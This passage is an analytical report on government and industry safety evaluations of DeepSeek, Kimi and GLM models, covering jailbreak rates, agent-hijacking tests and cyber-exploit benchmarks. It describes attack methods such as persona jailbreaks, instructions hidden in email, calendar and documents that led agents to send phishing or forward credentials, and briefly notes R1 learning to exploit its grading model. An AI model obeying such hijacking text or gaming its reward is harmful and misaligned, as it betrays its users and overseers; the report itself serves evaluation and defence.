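The threat intelligence firm Kela published its findings a few days before Cisco did. Fortune (2025) reported that Kela's researchers got R1 to help with ransomware and to give detailed instructions for making toxins and explosives, partly by telling it to answer as an "evil" character. Kela called R1 "significantly more vulnerable" than ChatGPT. SecurityWeek reported that several firms had found R1 vulnerable to old jailbreaks that other developers had already dealt with. This criticism is more specific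 than Cisco's because it concerns tricks that anyone could copy and DeepSeek could have trained against.

R1 failed 91% of jailbreak tests and 93% of malware-writing tests run by another company, AppSOC, according to HotHardware's *DeepSeek Test Exposes A Nightmare Of Security And Harmful Content Flaws*. These rates are lower than Cisco's 100%, but the difference doesn't mean much because AppSOC used its own tests. The testers used different methods and all found R1 easy to jailbreak, so that finding is solid. They provide far less evidence that it was easier to jailbreak than a comparable American model. Alex Polyakov, the head of Adversa AI, which also found R1 easy to jailbreak, told Wired that "every model can be broken" with enough effort.

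Cisco later tested a wider range of open-weight models. Its study of eight models from American, Chinese and French developers used attacks that continued over several messages, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*. Attack success rates ranged from about 26% for a small Google model to about 93%. In May 2026, Cisco's researchers also cautioned against relying on one kind of attack. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models with both single messages and longer conversations, and found that the combined results ranked the models differently from either test alone.

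## The US government's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published the kind of official test that Clark had asked for earlier that month. It was the first comprehensive assessment by a government agency of DeepSeek against leading American models, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). CAISI measured how well the models resisted jailbreaks and agent hijacking, how capable they were, what they cost to run, how often they repeated Communist Party narratives and how fast their use was growing.

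According to NIST's release, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (the original R1, its May update R1-0528, and the newer V3.1) with four American ones. Three of the American models are closed: GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship at the time; GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of it; and Anthropic's Opus 4. The fourth, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is open-weight. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private ones that it had built with universities and other federal agencies. Thirteen measured performance.

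Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that CAISI ran the models from local weights rather than through their developers' APIs. That can only be true of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of the other three models. For its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers and used cloud APIs for the OpenAI and Anthropic models. It warned that tests through DeepSeek's own API might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. If CAISI worked the same way in 2025, filters on the American companies' servers may have blocked some requests, while the DeepSeek models' only safeguard was their training.

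The release features the DeepSeek model that did best in each area. DeepSeek's newest model, V3.1, did best on capability and cost, while R1-0528 did best on both security tests. This selection favors DeepSeek, since any other choice would have widened the gaps. The headline results therefore come from two models, and the government technology site MeriTalk mistakenly attributed the hijacking result to DeepSeek's "most current" model.

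### The jailbreak test

CAISI first gave the models requests that NIST calls "overtly malicious", using "a common jailbreaking technique", and counted how many each model responded to. R1-0528 responded to 94% of the requests, and the US reference models to 8%. These percentages are attack success rates, the term used for Cisco's test.

The requests included phishing, malware and "other restricted uses", according to Ticong. Biology does not appear in NIST's release, Ticong's article, Axios's coverage or *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, Daily Security Review's unsigned account of the full report. The 94% figure therefore can't confirm what Amodei said in February about bioweapons, since a model may respond to questions about pathogens quite differently from questions about phishing.

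The release gives no figure for how often R1-0528 complied with the same requests without a jailbreak. Readers therefore can't tell whether the model seldom refuses such requests anyway or whether a well-known jailbreak overcame its training to refuse them. The difference matters to a company deciding what to do about the model, because a filter that recognises known jailbreaks helps only in the second case.

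NIST also doesn't explain in the release how CAISI chose the jailbreak. If CAISI used the same one on every model, the test was weaker than its 2026 method, which reported the most effective of 30 jailbreaks for each model, because developers can train a model to resist a common jailbreak and still leave it vulnerable to others. Cisco's results for GPT-4o had varied widely with the attack. The 8% would therefore be much more impressive if it reflects the most effective of many jailbreaks tried on each American model than if it reflects a single common one.

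How the responses were graded also matters, because "responded to" could mean anything from a vague start to a working set of instructions. Ticong writes that DeepSeek's models produced detailed outputs, which suggests that the answers had some substance, though they may still have been inaccurate.

The number of requests is a smaller worry. Suppose CAISI had used only 20, and R1-0528 had answered 19 of them while an American model answered two. If the two models were equally easy to jailbreak, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in ten million tests. CAISI found a real difference under the conditions it chose.

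Ticong gives different figures for public jailbreaks, 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. The American range is consistent with an average of 8%. The DeepSeek range excludes the 94% that NIST reports for R1-0528, so it may cover only R1 and V3.1, or be based on a different set of requests.

### What gpt-oss can have scored

The most useful comparison for this debate would be between DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because both are open-weight, but NIST gives no separate jailbreak score for gpt-oss in the release. It also doesn't list the models behind the 8%, although its phrase "U.S. reference models" would normally mean all four.

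If the 8% is a simple average of all four models, their rates add up to 32%, so gpt-oss's rate was at most 32%, and that high only if the other three blocked everything. If Ticong's range covers all four models, gpt-oss's rate was at most 12%. In either case, gpt-oss would have resisted this jailbreak far better than R1-0528 did. Both models have open weights, so open weights alone could not explain the difference. Filters on a company's servers would not explain it either if CAISI ran gpt-oss itself.

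Two of the American models, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, did much worse in a test by NBC News. Its reporters used a jailbreak on four OpenAI models: GPT-5-mini, both sizes of gpt-oss, and o4-mini, which CAISI had not included. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions*, the four "consistently agreed to help with extremely dangerous requests". One of them gave steps for making a pathogen that targets the immune system. NBC's result and CAISI's 8% can both be right only if the jailbreaks, requests or grading differed greatly. At the least, the 8% does not show that GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss are hard to jailbreak in general.

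### The agent hijacking test

In the hijacking test, CAISI gave each model tools and an ordinary task in a simulated environment, where it also encountered an attacker's instructions meant to divert it from the task. NIST reports that hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on their users' login credentials. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as the "evaluated U.S. frontier models".

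NIST refers to "frontier" models for the hijacking test but "reference models" for the jailbreak test, and the two groups may not be the same. GPT-5 and Opus 4 were clearly frontier models in September 2025, while GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss were cheaper and weaker. If CAISI left those two out of the hijacking test, the result compares DeepSeek only with the most expensive American models and not with gpt-oss, the open-weight alternative. The release does not make clear whether they were included.

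A ratio is also a poor measure of the size of the danger. R1-0528 can't have followed more than 100% of the instructions, so the American rate was at most about 8%. But a ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1% or 84% against 7%. In an office that used R1-0528, about one attack in eight would succeed in the first case and about five in six in the second.

Press accounts of the full report provide a few actual rates, though not for R1-0528.

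| Test | DeepSeek result | American result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | R1-0528: 94% | Reference models: 8% | NIST |
| Jailbreak | DeepSeek models: 95–100% | US models: 5–12% | Ticong |
| Hijacking, average | R1-0528: 12 times the US rate | Frontier models: no rate given | NIST |
| Hijacking to steal two-factor login codes | R1: 37% | US models: 4% | Ticong |
| Hijacking to send phishing emails | V3.1: 48% | Leading US model: 0% | Daily Security Review |

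In the login code test, R1 was about nine times as likely to obey as the American models. The phishing result has no ratio because the American models' rate was zero, so CAISI probably averaged the rates across its tasks before dividing. R1's rates of 37% and 48% are bad even without a comparison, because an agent that reads hundreds of emails a week would soon be compromised if every second or third malicious one took control of it.

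The low American rates depend on the attacks that CAISI used. NIST concluded from the January 2025 experiments on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that evaluators must use attacks optimised for the system they are testing. Attacks taken from older work could therefore have made the American models look safer than they would be against a determined opponent. The ranking is probably still sound. After a later hacking competition with the security company Gray Swan, NIST reported that attacks which beat the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. An attacker who can hijack the best American agents can therefore probably hijack DeepSeek's with the same text.

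Of everything in the evaluation, this test bears most directly on government use, even of self-hosted copies.

### Capability, cost, censorship and adoption

NIST found that the best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every benchmark. Ticong reports that GPT-5 scored 74% and V3.1 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and that the American models scored 63% to 67% and V3.1 55% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models fix real software. Scores on science and general knowledge were similar, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*. GPT-5-mini performed about as well as V3.1 across the 13 performance benchmarks and cost 35% less on average. CAISI asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party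 narratives as the American ones. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, and V3.1 handled 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models.

Several of these figures changed when others reported them. MeriTalk wrote that DeepSeek cost 35% more, when the original figure was that GPT-5-mini cost "35% less". If a job costs $1.00 with V3.1 and 65 cents with GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek costs 54% more, so the mistake made DeepSeek look less expensive than it was. NIST's statement that the best American model solves "over 20% more tasks" in software and cyber work is also easy to misread. By Ticong's figures, GPT-5 solved 22% more tasks than V3.1 on SWE-bench Verified but 85% more on Cybench. MeriTalk simplified this to DeepSeek being 20% behind.

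NIST reviewed records of the models' attempts at Cybench and found three instances in which GPT-5 had solved an exercise by looking up the answer online. It found none for Opus 4, R1 or R1-0528. Cybench has 40 exercises, so even if all three instances came from a single run, discounting them would lower GPT-5's score by only 7.5 percentage points, leaving it far ahead of V3.1.

The fourfold gap in Party narratives seems to come mostly from answers in Chinese. Ticong reports that V3.1 scored 12% in Chinese and 5% in English, against 2% to 3% for the American models, so its English score was only about double theirs. NIST (2025) later described the score as the average share of Party talking points that a model aligns with when asked a question. Ticong's wording wrongly implies that 12% of the answers were propaganda.

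The cost finding is now out of date. In 2026, NIST found DeepSeek V4 Pro more cost-efficient than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Ticong gives response times of 1.7 seconds for DeepSeek and 1.2 seconds for the leading American models, but the difference may have nothing to do with DeepSeek, because when a tester runs the weights itself, the speed depends a good deal on the tester's hardware.

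### The report's limits and Lutnick's statement

CAISI's researchers called their findings preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested, according to Daily Security Review. They wanted later work to cover more areas, more ways of deploying the models and safety over a longer period. They also acknowledged that pairing V3.1 with a smaller American model was an imperfect way to compare costs. MeriTalk called the report a "preliminary snapshot", and Digital Policy Alert called the findings "interim".

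NIST's release included none of these cautions. It came closest by saying only that DeepSeek's shortcomings "may pose a risk" to application developers, consumers and national security.

In the release's second paragraph, before the detailed findings, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He said this weakness was more than technical and showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

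DeepSeek was the only Chinese company whose models CAISI tested. The evaluation did not cover models from Alibaba or Moonshot AI, or from foreign companies outside China such as France's Mistral. Like Lutnick, Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies stretched the result, telling Axios that the evaluation confirmed that "PRC models are easier to subvert". That may have been a fair guess about Chinese models in general, but the evaluation did not test it.

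Lutnick also based his claim of danger on the wrong finding. He said that DeepSeek trails and did not mention jailbreaks or hijacking. Trailing makes a model a poor purchase, but it doesn't make it dangerous. Relying on a foreign supplier can be dangerous when the supplier can cut off the product, but DeepSeek can't take back weights that people have downloaded. The hijacking result would have supported the word "dangerous" much better, at least for agents that handle email and passwords.

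His claim of dominance holds for closed models. In December, NIST (2025) published capability scores for the models from the September evaluation. V3.1 beat gpt-oss, an open American model, on six of the eight benchmarks shown, all but the two on cyber skills. A business choosing between these two models to run on its own machines would have found the Chinese one more capable at most tasks. Anyone who read only the release would not have known this, because NIST compared V3.1 there with the best American model, which was closed.

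NIST updated the release on 20 November 2025, but the page does not explain what changed. The main numbers stayed the same. *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* (Werner, 2025) had reported the same 94%, 8%, factor of 12, 35% and rise of nearly 1,000% on 2 October. The release still includes Lutnick's statement.

### Hartford's critique

Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford discloses in the essay that he makes Dolphin, a family of "uncensored" models. He has a stake in open weights and a low opinion of refusals, but he also knows how these models work. Despite his tone, he agrees that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than heavily safety-tuned American ones, that they sometimes echo the Chinese government, and that sending sensitive data to DeepSeek's API is a real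 problem.

Hartford's main technical complaint is that CAISI did not compare DeepSeek with other open models. He argues that such a comparison would have shown that open models in general have fewer layers of safety than proprietary ones. But CAISI did include an open American model, gpt-oss. Hartford seems to have overlooked this, although elsewhere in the essay he calls the larger gpt-oss model "hilariously easy to jailbreak".

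Part of Hartford's complaint still holds after the correction. One open model is too few for a good comparison, and CAISI left out Meta's Llama and Mistral's models, both of which Hartford names. Cisco had jailbroken Llama on 96% of its requests in January, so including Llama might have made DeepSeek look ordinary. NIST could also have addressed the complaint in advance by publishing gpt-oss's score next to R1-0528's. The release gives only an average for the American models, so readers can't tell how much of the gap separates Chinese from American models and how much separates open from closed ones.

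Hartford also wanted a comparison with early American models, asking how easily people could have jailbroken GPT-3 in 2020. The answer wouldn't matter to someone choosing a model in late 2025, when GPT-3 was no longer on offer, but it would help explain DeepSeek's result. If American models from a year earlier had failed as often as R1-0528, that would suggest DeepSeek was late to safety work and might catch up. Cisco's 86% failure rate for GPT-4o points that way, though Cisco used a different test. CAISI has since made a similar comparison in its GLM-5.2 assessment, which includes earlier leading models from the US and China.

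He calls the private benchmarks "advocacy research" because nobody can reproduce them. But keeping them secret stops developers from training on the test, as with Anthropic's questions, and some of CAISI's 19 benchmarks were public. Anyone with enough computing power can run V3.1 on Cybench or SWE-bench Verified and check the scores. This is easier with DeepSeek's models than with GPT-5 because a downloaded copy never changes. His objection is stronger for the security tests. NIST could have stated in the release how many requests and which jailbreak it used, and what counted as a response, without helping anyone cheat.

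CAISI compared the cost of completing whole tasks at a similar level of performance. Hartford misstates this, writing that CAISI "allegedly" found DeepSeek more expensive per token and gave no method. DeepSeek's list prices per token, the unit of text by which companies charge, were lower, as Ticong explains. But a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it needs many of them.

His point about political bias is stronger. CAISI put the same questions about China to every model, but it had no matching set to test whether American models repeat American official narratives, because the AI Action Plan had called only for testing on Chinese talking points. The results therefore show that DeepSeek's models lean further towards the Chinese Communist Party's account of events, but they don't show which country's models are more biased overall.

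Hartford's broadest charge is that NIST blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running the weights locally, which doesn't. He is right that NIST cited downloads as a sign of growing risk without explaining that a downloaded model sends nothing to DeepSeek. He is also right that the release contains no evidence of backdoors or spying, but NIST did not claim to have found any. The login credentials described in the release went to a simulated attacker who had hijacked the agent, and DeepSeek had no part in the attack.

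The charge does not fit the tests themselves well. CAISI's findings on jailbreaks, hijacking and censorship concern the model's own behavior, so they apply to a self-hosted copy at least as much as to the app, where DeepSeek could add filters. Hartford invites readers to run the weights locally, open a network monitor and watch "exactly zero packets" leave the machine. They would see this with a chatbot that has no tools. But if the model runs as an agent that can send email, and it follows a hidden instruction in a message to forward the user's passwords, the user's own email program will send them, even though the weights themselves transmit nothing.

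## The government's later assessments of Kimi, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2

After September 2025, CAISI evaluated more Chinese models, publishing results for four of them, from three companies, by the end of July 2026. The first two evaluations contain no results on refusals, jailbreaks or hijacking. CAISI reported safeguard test results again in July 2026, in its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which describes its methods in far more detail than NIST's press release on DeepSeek did.

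| Models tested | Published | Capability | Refusals | Jailbreaks | Hijacking | Censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | No figure in the release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | Cyber and biology | Cyber and biology | Yes | No |
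| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Cyber only | Cyber attack tasks only | No | No | No |

### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model up to then, though only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1 and still behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 at hacking and software tasks. It scored higher than the open American model gpt-oss on seven of eight benchmarks. When asked about sensitive subjects, it agreed on average with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions since September, so these figures can't be compared with the earlier ones for DeepSeek. Few people were using the model, which in its first month had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face as R1 had in the same period, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss.

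The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, is about capability and cost. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. To estimate this gap, CAISI gives every model an ability score and every task a difficulty score, fitted so that the difference between them predicts how often the model solves the task. It then looks for an American model with a similar score, in this case GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. Each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

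According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro is level with models only two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones DeepSeek did badly on.

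The price result had reversed since 2025. V4 Pro usually cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, with differences ranging from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because no other American model was both good enough and cheap enough for the comparison.

CAISI did not report whether DeepSeek's V4 Pro was easier or harder to jailbreak than R1 until July, when it compared GLM-5.2 with V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

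### Malicious requests and exploit development

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its general ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, then six months old, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, then four months old. In its own tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also found GLM-5.2 about as good as Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks.

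CAISI tested the model's cyber safeguards in two ways, and the results point in opposite directions.

In the first test it sent GLM-5.2 the 30 openly malicious requests, once unchanged and once inside a jailbreak. The model refused most of them both times, even under the most effective of the 30 public jailbreaks. R1-0528 did much worse in 2025, responding to 94% of malicious requests, but the two tests measured compliance slightly differently. The 2026 test counted only full compliance, which lowers GLM-5.2's compliance rate, and used the most effective of 30 jailbreaks, which raises it.

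A patient attacker would still do better than the test suggests. CAISI reports the success rate of one jailbreak across all the requests, but someone who wants a single answer can try all 30 jailbreak wordings on one request, which is closer to how Cisco counted successes. The requests were also single messages, unlike the longer conversations in Cisco's later tests.

CAISI's second test used ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. The benchmark is built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can, meaning code that uses the flaw to attack the program. CAISI let each model work for up to 300 messages and recorded how many it completed before it refused or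 a filter cut it off.

GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit tasks. The sample is small, and a model that refuses 30% of such tasks would refuse none of ten about one time in 35. Still, the result contrasts clearly with the first test, where the requests stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to refuse requests that state such a purpose, which the exploit tasks did not. CAISI concludes more cautiously that the safeguards "do not fully prevent assistance" with attacks when nothing in the request sounds malicious.

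It is harder to say whether the model should have refused, because security researchers build exploits to find out how serious a flaw is, and a model that always declined would be of little use to them. But an attacker loses nothing by leaving his purpose out of the prompt, so the practical limit on him was GLM-5.2's skill. Over the full benchmark, GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the available milestones, which run from crashing the program to taking it over. GPT-5.5 reached 41% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57%, both with their filters switched off.

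### Scoring by compliance and scoring by detail

CAISI gave each answer in the cyber and biology request sets two scores, one for full compliance and one for detail. An AI grader judged compliance. The detail score is the percentage of relevant keywords, from a list specific to each question, that appear in the answer.

A response that complies more fully can have a lower detail score. Suppose a request about evading antivirus software has a list of 20 keywords. One response, written in the voice of a film villain, agrees to everything and boasts for three paragraphs but uses only three of the keywords. A grader might well call it fully compliant, but its detail score is 15%. Another response declines to write the program, then explains in general terms how such programs work, using nine of the keywords. It isn't fully compliant, but its detail score is 45%, and it probably gives the reader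 more information.

Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. On the cyber requests, answers to the best jailbreak tended to contain fewer of the keywords than answers to the plain request, and CAISI saw the same tendency in biology. CAISI does not explain the drop. One likely reason is that a jailbreak gives the model a second task, such as staying in character or keeping to a strange format, which makes the technical content worse. The model may also recognise a well-known jailbreak and refuse briefly, when it would have answered the plain request with partial help or a lecture that included some of the keywords.

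Cisco's test of R1 could not detect such a loss of detail, because HarmBench's rules count any clear attempt to comply. The detail score also has a weakness, because it counts a keyword even if the sentence containing it is false.

### The biology questions

That weakness matters most in biology. CAISI tested the models on a private set of sensitive biology questions and does not disclose how many it contains. GLM-5.2 fully complied much more often than the American models, with and without a jailbreak, and its answers contained more of the relevant detail. It complied less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. This is the first published government result that bears on Amodei's February 2025 statements about DeepSeek. It supports what he said about refusals, because the Chinese models blocked fewer requests than the American ones.

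It doesn't show that the answers would help anyone make a weapon, because CAISI did not grade their accuracy.

The report also has scores for general scientific knowledge, which might help fill the gap. GLM-5.2 got 91% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, it got 75%, while Opus 4.8 got 80%. A model with these scores presumably gives sensible answers about microbes.

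But scores like these have been a poor guide to performance on questions about dangerous pathogens before. In the table CAISI published with its Kimi evaluation, DeepSeek's R1-0528 got 81% on GPQA and Anthropic's Opus 4 got 79%. On Anthropic's private tests about pandemic pathogens, Clark reported about 22 out of 100 for the same DeepSeek model and over 80 for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside Opus 4. GLM-5.2 could score anywhere between those two on the pathogen tests, and CAISI's published results don't show where.

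CAISI also describes the biology questions only as "sensitive", not as malicious, and a vaccine researcher might ask some of them. A high compliance rate is therefore partly a sign of danger and partly a sign that the model is useful to biologists. A low rate may mean that a company chose to refuse some legitimate users as a precaution.

The assessments don't measure uplift, which is how much AI adds to what people can do, and the center seems to be aware of this. NIST has since asked for public comments, until 22 February 2027, on a draft guide to evaluating uplift.

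### No public hijacking attack succeeded

GLM-5.2's best result was on agent hijacking, where none of the attacks in CAISI's final test succeeded. CAISI ran the model as an office assistant with simulated email, calendar and documents, and hid an attacker's instructions in each of the three. With four malicious tasks, this made twelve combinations of task and hiding place. For each combination, CAISI tried 31 public attacks on a practice set, chose the one that worked best on the model being tested, and used it on new scenarios for the final test.

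It is good practice to use one set of scenarios to choose the attack and another to measure its success rate. If a tester uses the same scenarios for both, some of the chosen attack's success is luck, and the measured rate is too high.

A model that resists every public attack tried on it can still be hijacked, as the January 2025 experiments with tailored attacks had shown. CAISI therefore also used an automated system that repeatedly generates new attacks and tests them on the model. CAISI ran the full search five times, on a single task with the attack hidden in the same place. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

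The result is rather favorable for an agency or company thinking of running a Chinese model on its own servers. GLM-5.2 did not have the weakness that DeepSeek's agents had shown in 2025 to attacks an ordinary criminal could copy from the internet. CAISI hedges the comparison with "probably" and "potentially", which seems right because its search covered only one malicious task.

### What CAISI disclosed about its settings

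Appendices are seldom the most interesting part of a government report, but this one answers several questions that NIST's 2025 release had left open.

For the safeguard and hijacking tests, CAISI ran Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards that the public gets, including subject-specific classifiers where the developer had set them up. It added no filters to GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, to match what a self-hosting user would have. The American models' refusal rates therefore reflect both training and filters, while the Chinese models' rates reflect training alone.

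For the capability tests, by contrast, it switched off the system-level safeguards on Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview so that refusals would not lower their scores. The American models' capability scores and safeguard scores therefore come from different set-ups, and no ordinary customer could have bought the one used for the capability tests.

| Test | American closed models | Chinese open-weight models |
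|---|---|---|
| Capability | System-level safeguards off | None added |
| Refusals, jailbreaks, hijacking | System-level safeguards on | None added |
| Model-level safeguards | Left in place | Left in place |

CAISI did not test Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own API, or the services of other companies that host their models, so a business that uses GLM-5.2 through a cloud provider that adds its own filters might see more refusals than CAISI did. CAISI also did not test any model that had been modified to remove its trained refusals.

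CAISI disclosed that it ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, in which each weight takes up half the memory, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own customers. To rule out mistakes, CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published capability tests and got matching results. This is a reasonable check on the model's ability, but a weaker one on its refusals, for which Z.ai had published no scores to compare.

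### A "mixed" verdict in place of a warning

NIST's headline for its 2025 release on DeepSeek included the words "Finds Shortcomings and Risks". The summary began by listing the areas where DeepSeek lagged (performance, cost, security and adoption), and Lutnick's statement about American dominance followed. CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July. The summary of that assessment has a plain title, quotes no official, and begins with the finding that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world. It calls the results on safeguards and security "mixed" and notes that users who host any open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

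Some of the difference is because GLM-5.2 did better than R1-0528. But the tone had already changed by December 2025, when the Kimi K2 Thinking page had a neutral title and no statement from the secretary, although Kimi lagged behind the American models and repeated Party talking points in Chinese. The change did not follow the appointment of a new secretary either, because Lutnick still held the post in August 2026.

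Censorship results, which appeared in earlier evaluations, are missing from those of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Khanna (2026), by then the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, asked whether CAISI would resume those tests. He also asked about the center's leadership and about press reports that officials had blocked it from publishing assessments. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, had lost the job of director in April after four days, and his successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Khanna writes on the first page of the letter that Fall resigned, but on the second that the White House "ousted" him.

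CAISI thus kept publishing jailbreak results after it stopped publishing censorship results, although the AI Action Plan had explicitly requested the censorship tests and not the jailbreak tests. CAISI may still have run the censorship tests without publishing the results, since the plan asks for publication only "as appropriate".

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American assessment of Moonshot's model, came out six days after the GLM-5.2 summary and covers only cyber attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's own report had given GLM-5.2 21%, so differences of a few points mean little. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

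The institutes also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack required 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to the many companies that are small and badly protected.

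The assessment's only finding on safeguards is that nothing built into Kimi K3 stopped it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests. UK AISI and CAISI give no refusal count and no jailbreak, hijacking or biology results. They ran the closed American models with system-level safeguards off, so this assessment can't be used to compare Chinese and American models' safeguards. Moonshot had not yet released the weights when the institutes published, and the institutes ran fewer tests than usual, citing "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup".

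Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026, it warned that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to the article, the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. The delay is evidence against the view that Chinese developers don't care about safety.

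In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) repeated that finding in its joint report with the Select Committee on the CCP and added that anyone could strip the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

The most specific figures on those safeguards come from Anthropic, a competitor. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. They described GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards", despite two weeks of work to strengthen them.

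This appears to contradict CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests even under the best public jailbreak. Z.ai's safeguards may have weakened between the two versions, perhaps while it was training the newer one to be better at security work. It is at least as likely that the tests differ. GLM-5.2 had refused requests with a stated criminal purpose and worked through every exploit task without one, so it could have scored close to 0% or close to 100% depending on which kind the tester sent.

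## Safety results from DeepSeek, Chinese institutes and independent researchers

DeepSeek published its own safety results in September 2025, eight months after releasing R1 and in the same month that Clark complained about its silence. The results accompanied *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, when it appeared in *Nature*. DeepSeek's jailbreak figures are nearly as bad as those its American critics reported.

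R1 had some safety training. DeepSeek's researchers collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, trained a grading model on them, and used its grades to reward R1 in the last phase of training. That phase had 1,700 steps, but the grades for safety and helpfulness counted only in the final 400, because the researchers had found that longer use could teach R1 to exploit the grading model. This account contradicts Clark's statement to Congress that DeepSeek does no safety work beyond enforcing party doctrine. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, an independent academic study from April 2025, more accurately describes R1 as a model without "extensive safety training".

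DeepSeek's own service also has a system-level safeguard, which the company calls a risk control system. Software compares each user message with a list of keywords. If there is a match, DeepSeek-V3 checks the message and R1's answer against eleven written rules, and the system can then retract the exchange. One rule forbids advice on making weapons, drugs and "controlled biochemicals", and another requires answers to comply with local laws and policies. The system does not come with R1's weights, but DeepSeek published the instructions it gives to V3 and advises anyone who offers R1 as a service to build something similar.

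### R1 with and without DeepSeek's filter

DeepSeek's most informative test used 1,120 questions of its own, half in Chinese and half their English translations. GPT-4o graded each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. DeepSeek then attached the questions to jailbreaks picked at random from a collection of 2,232 and ran the test again.

| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks | Refusals, jailbreaks |
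|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
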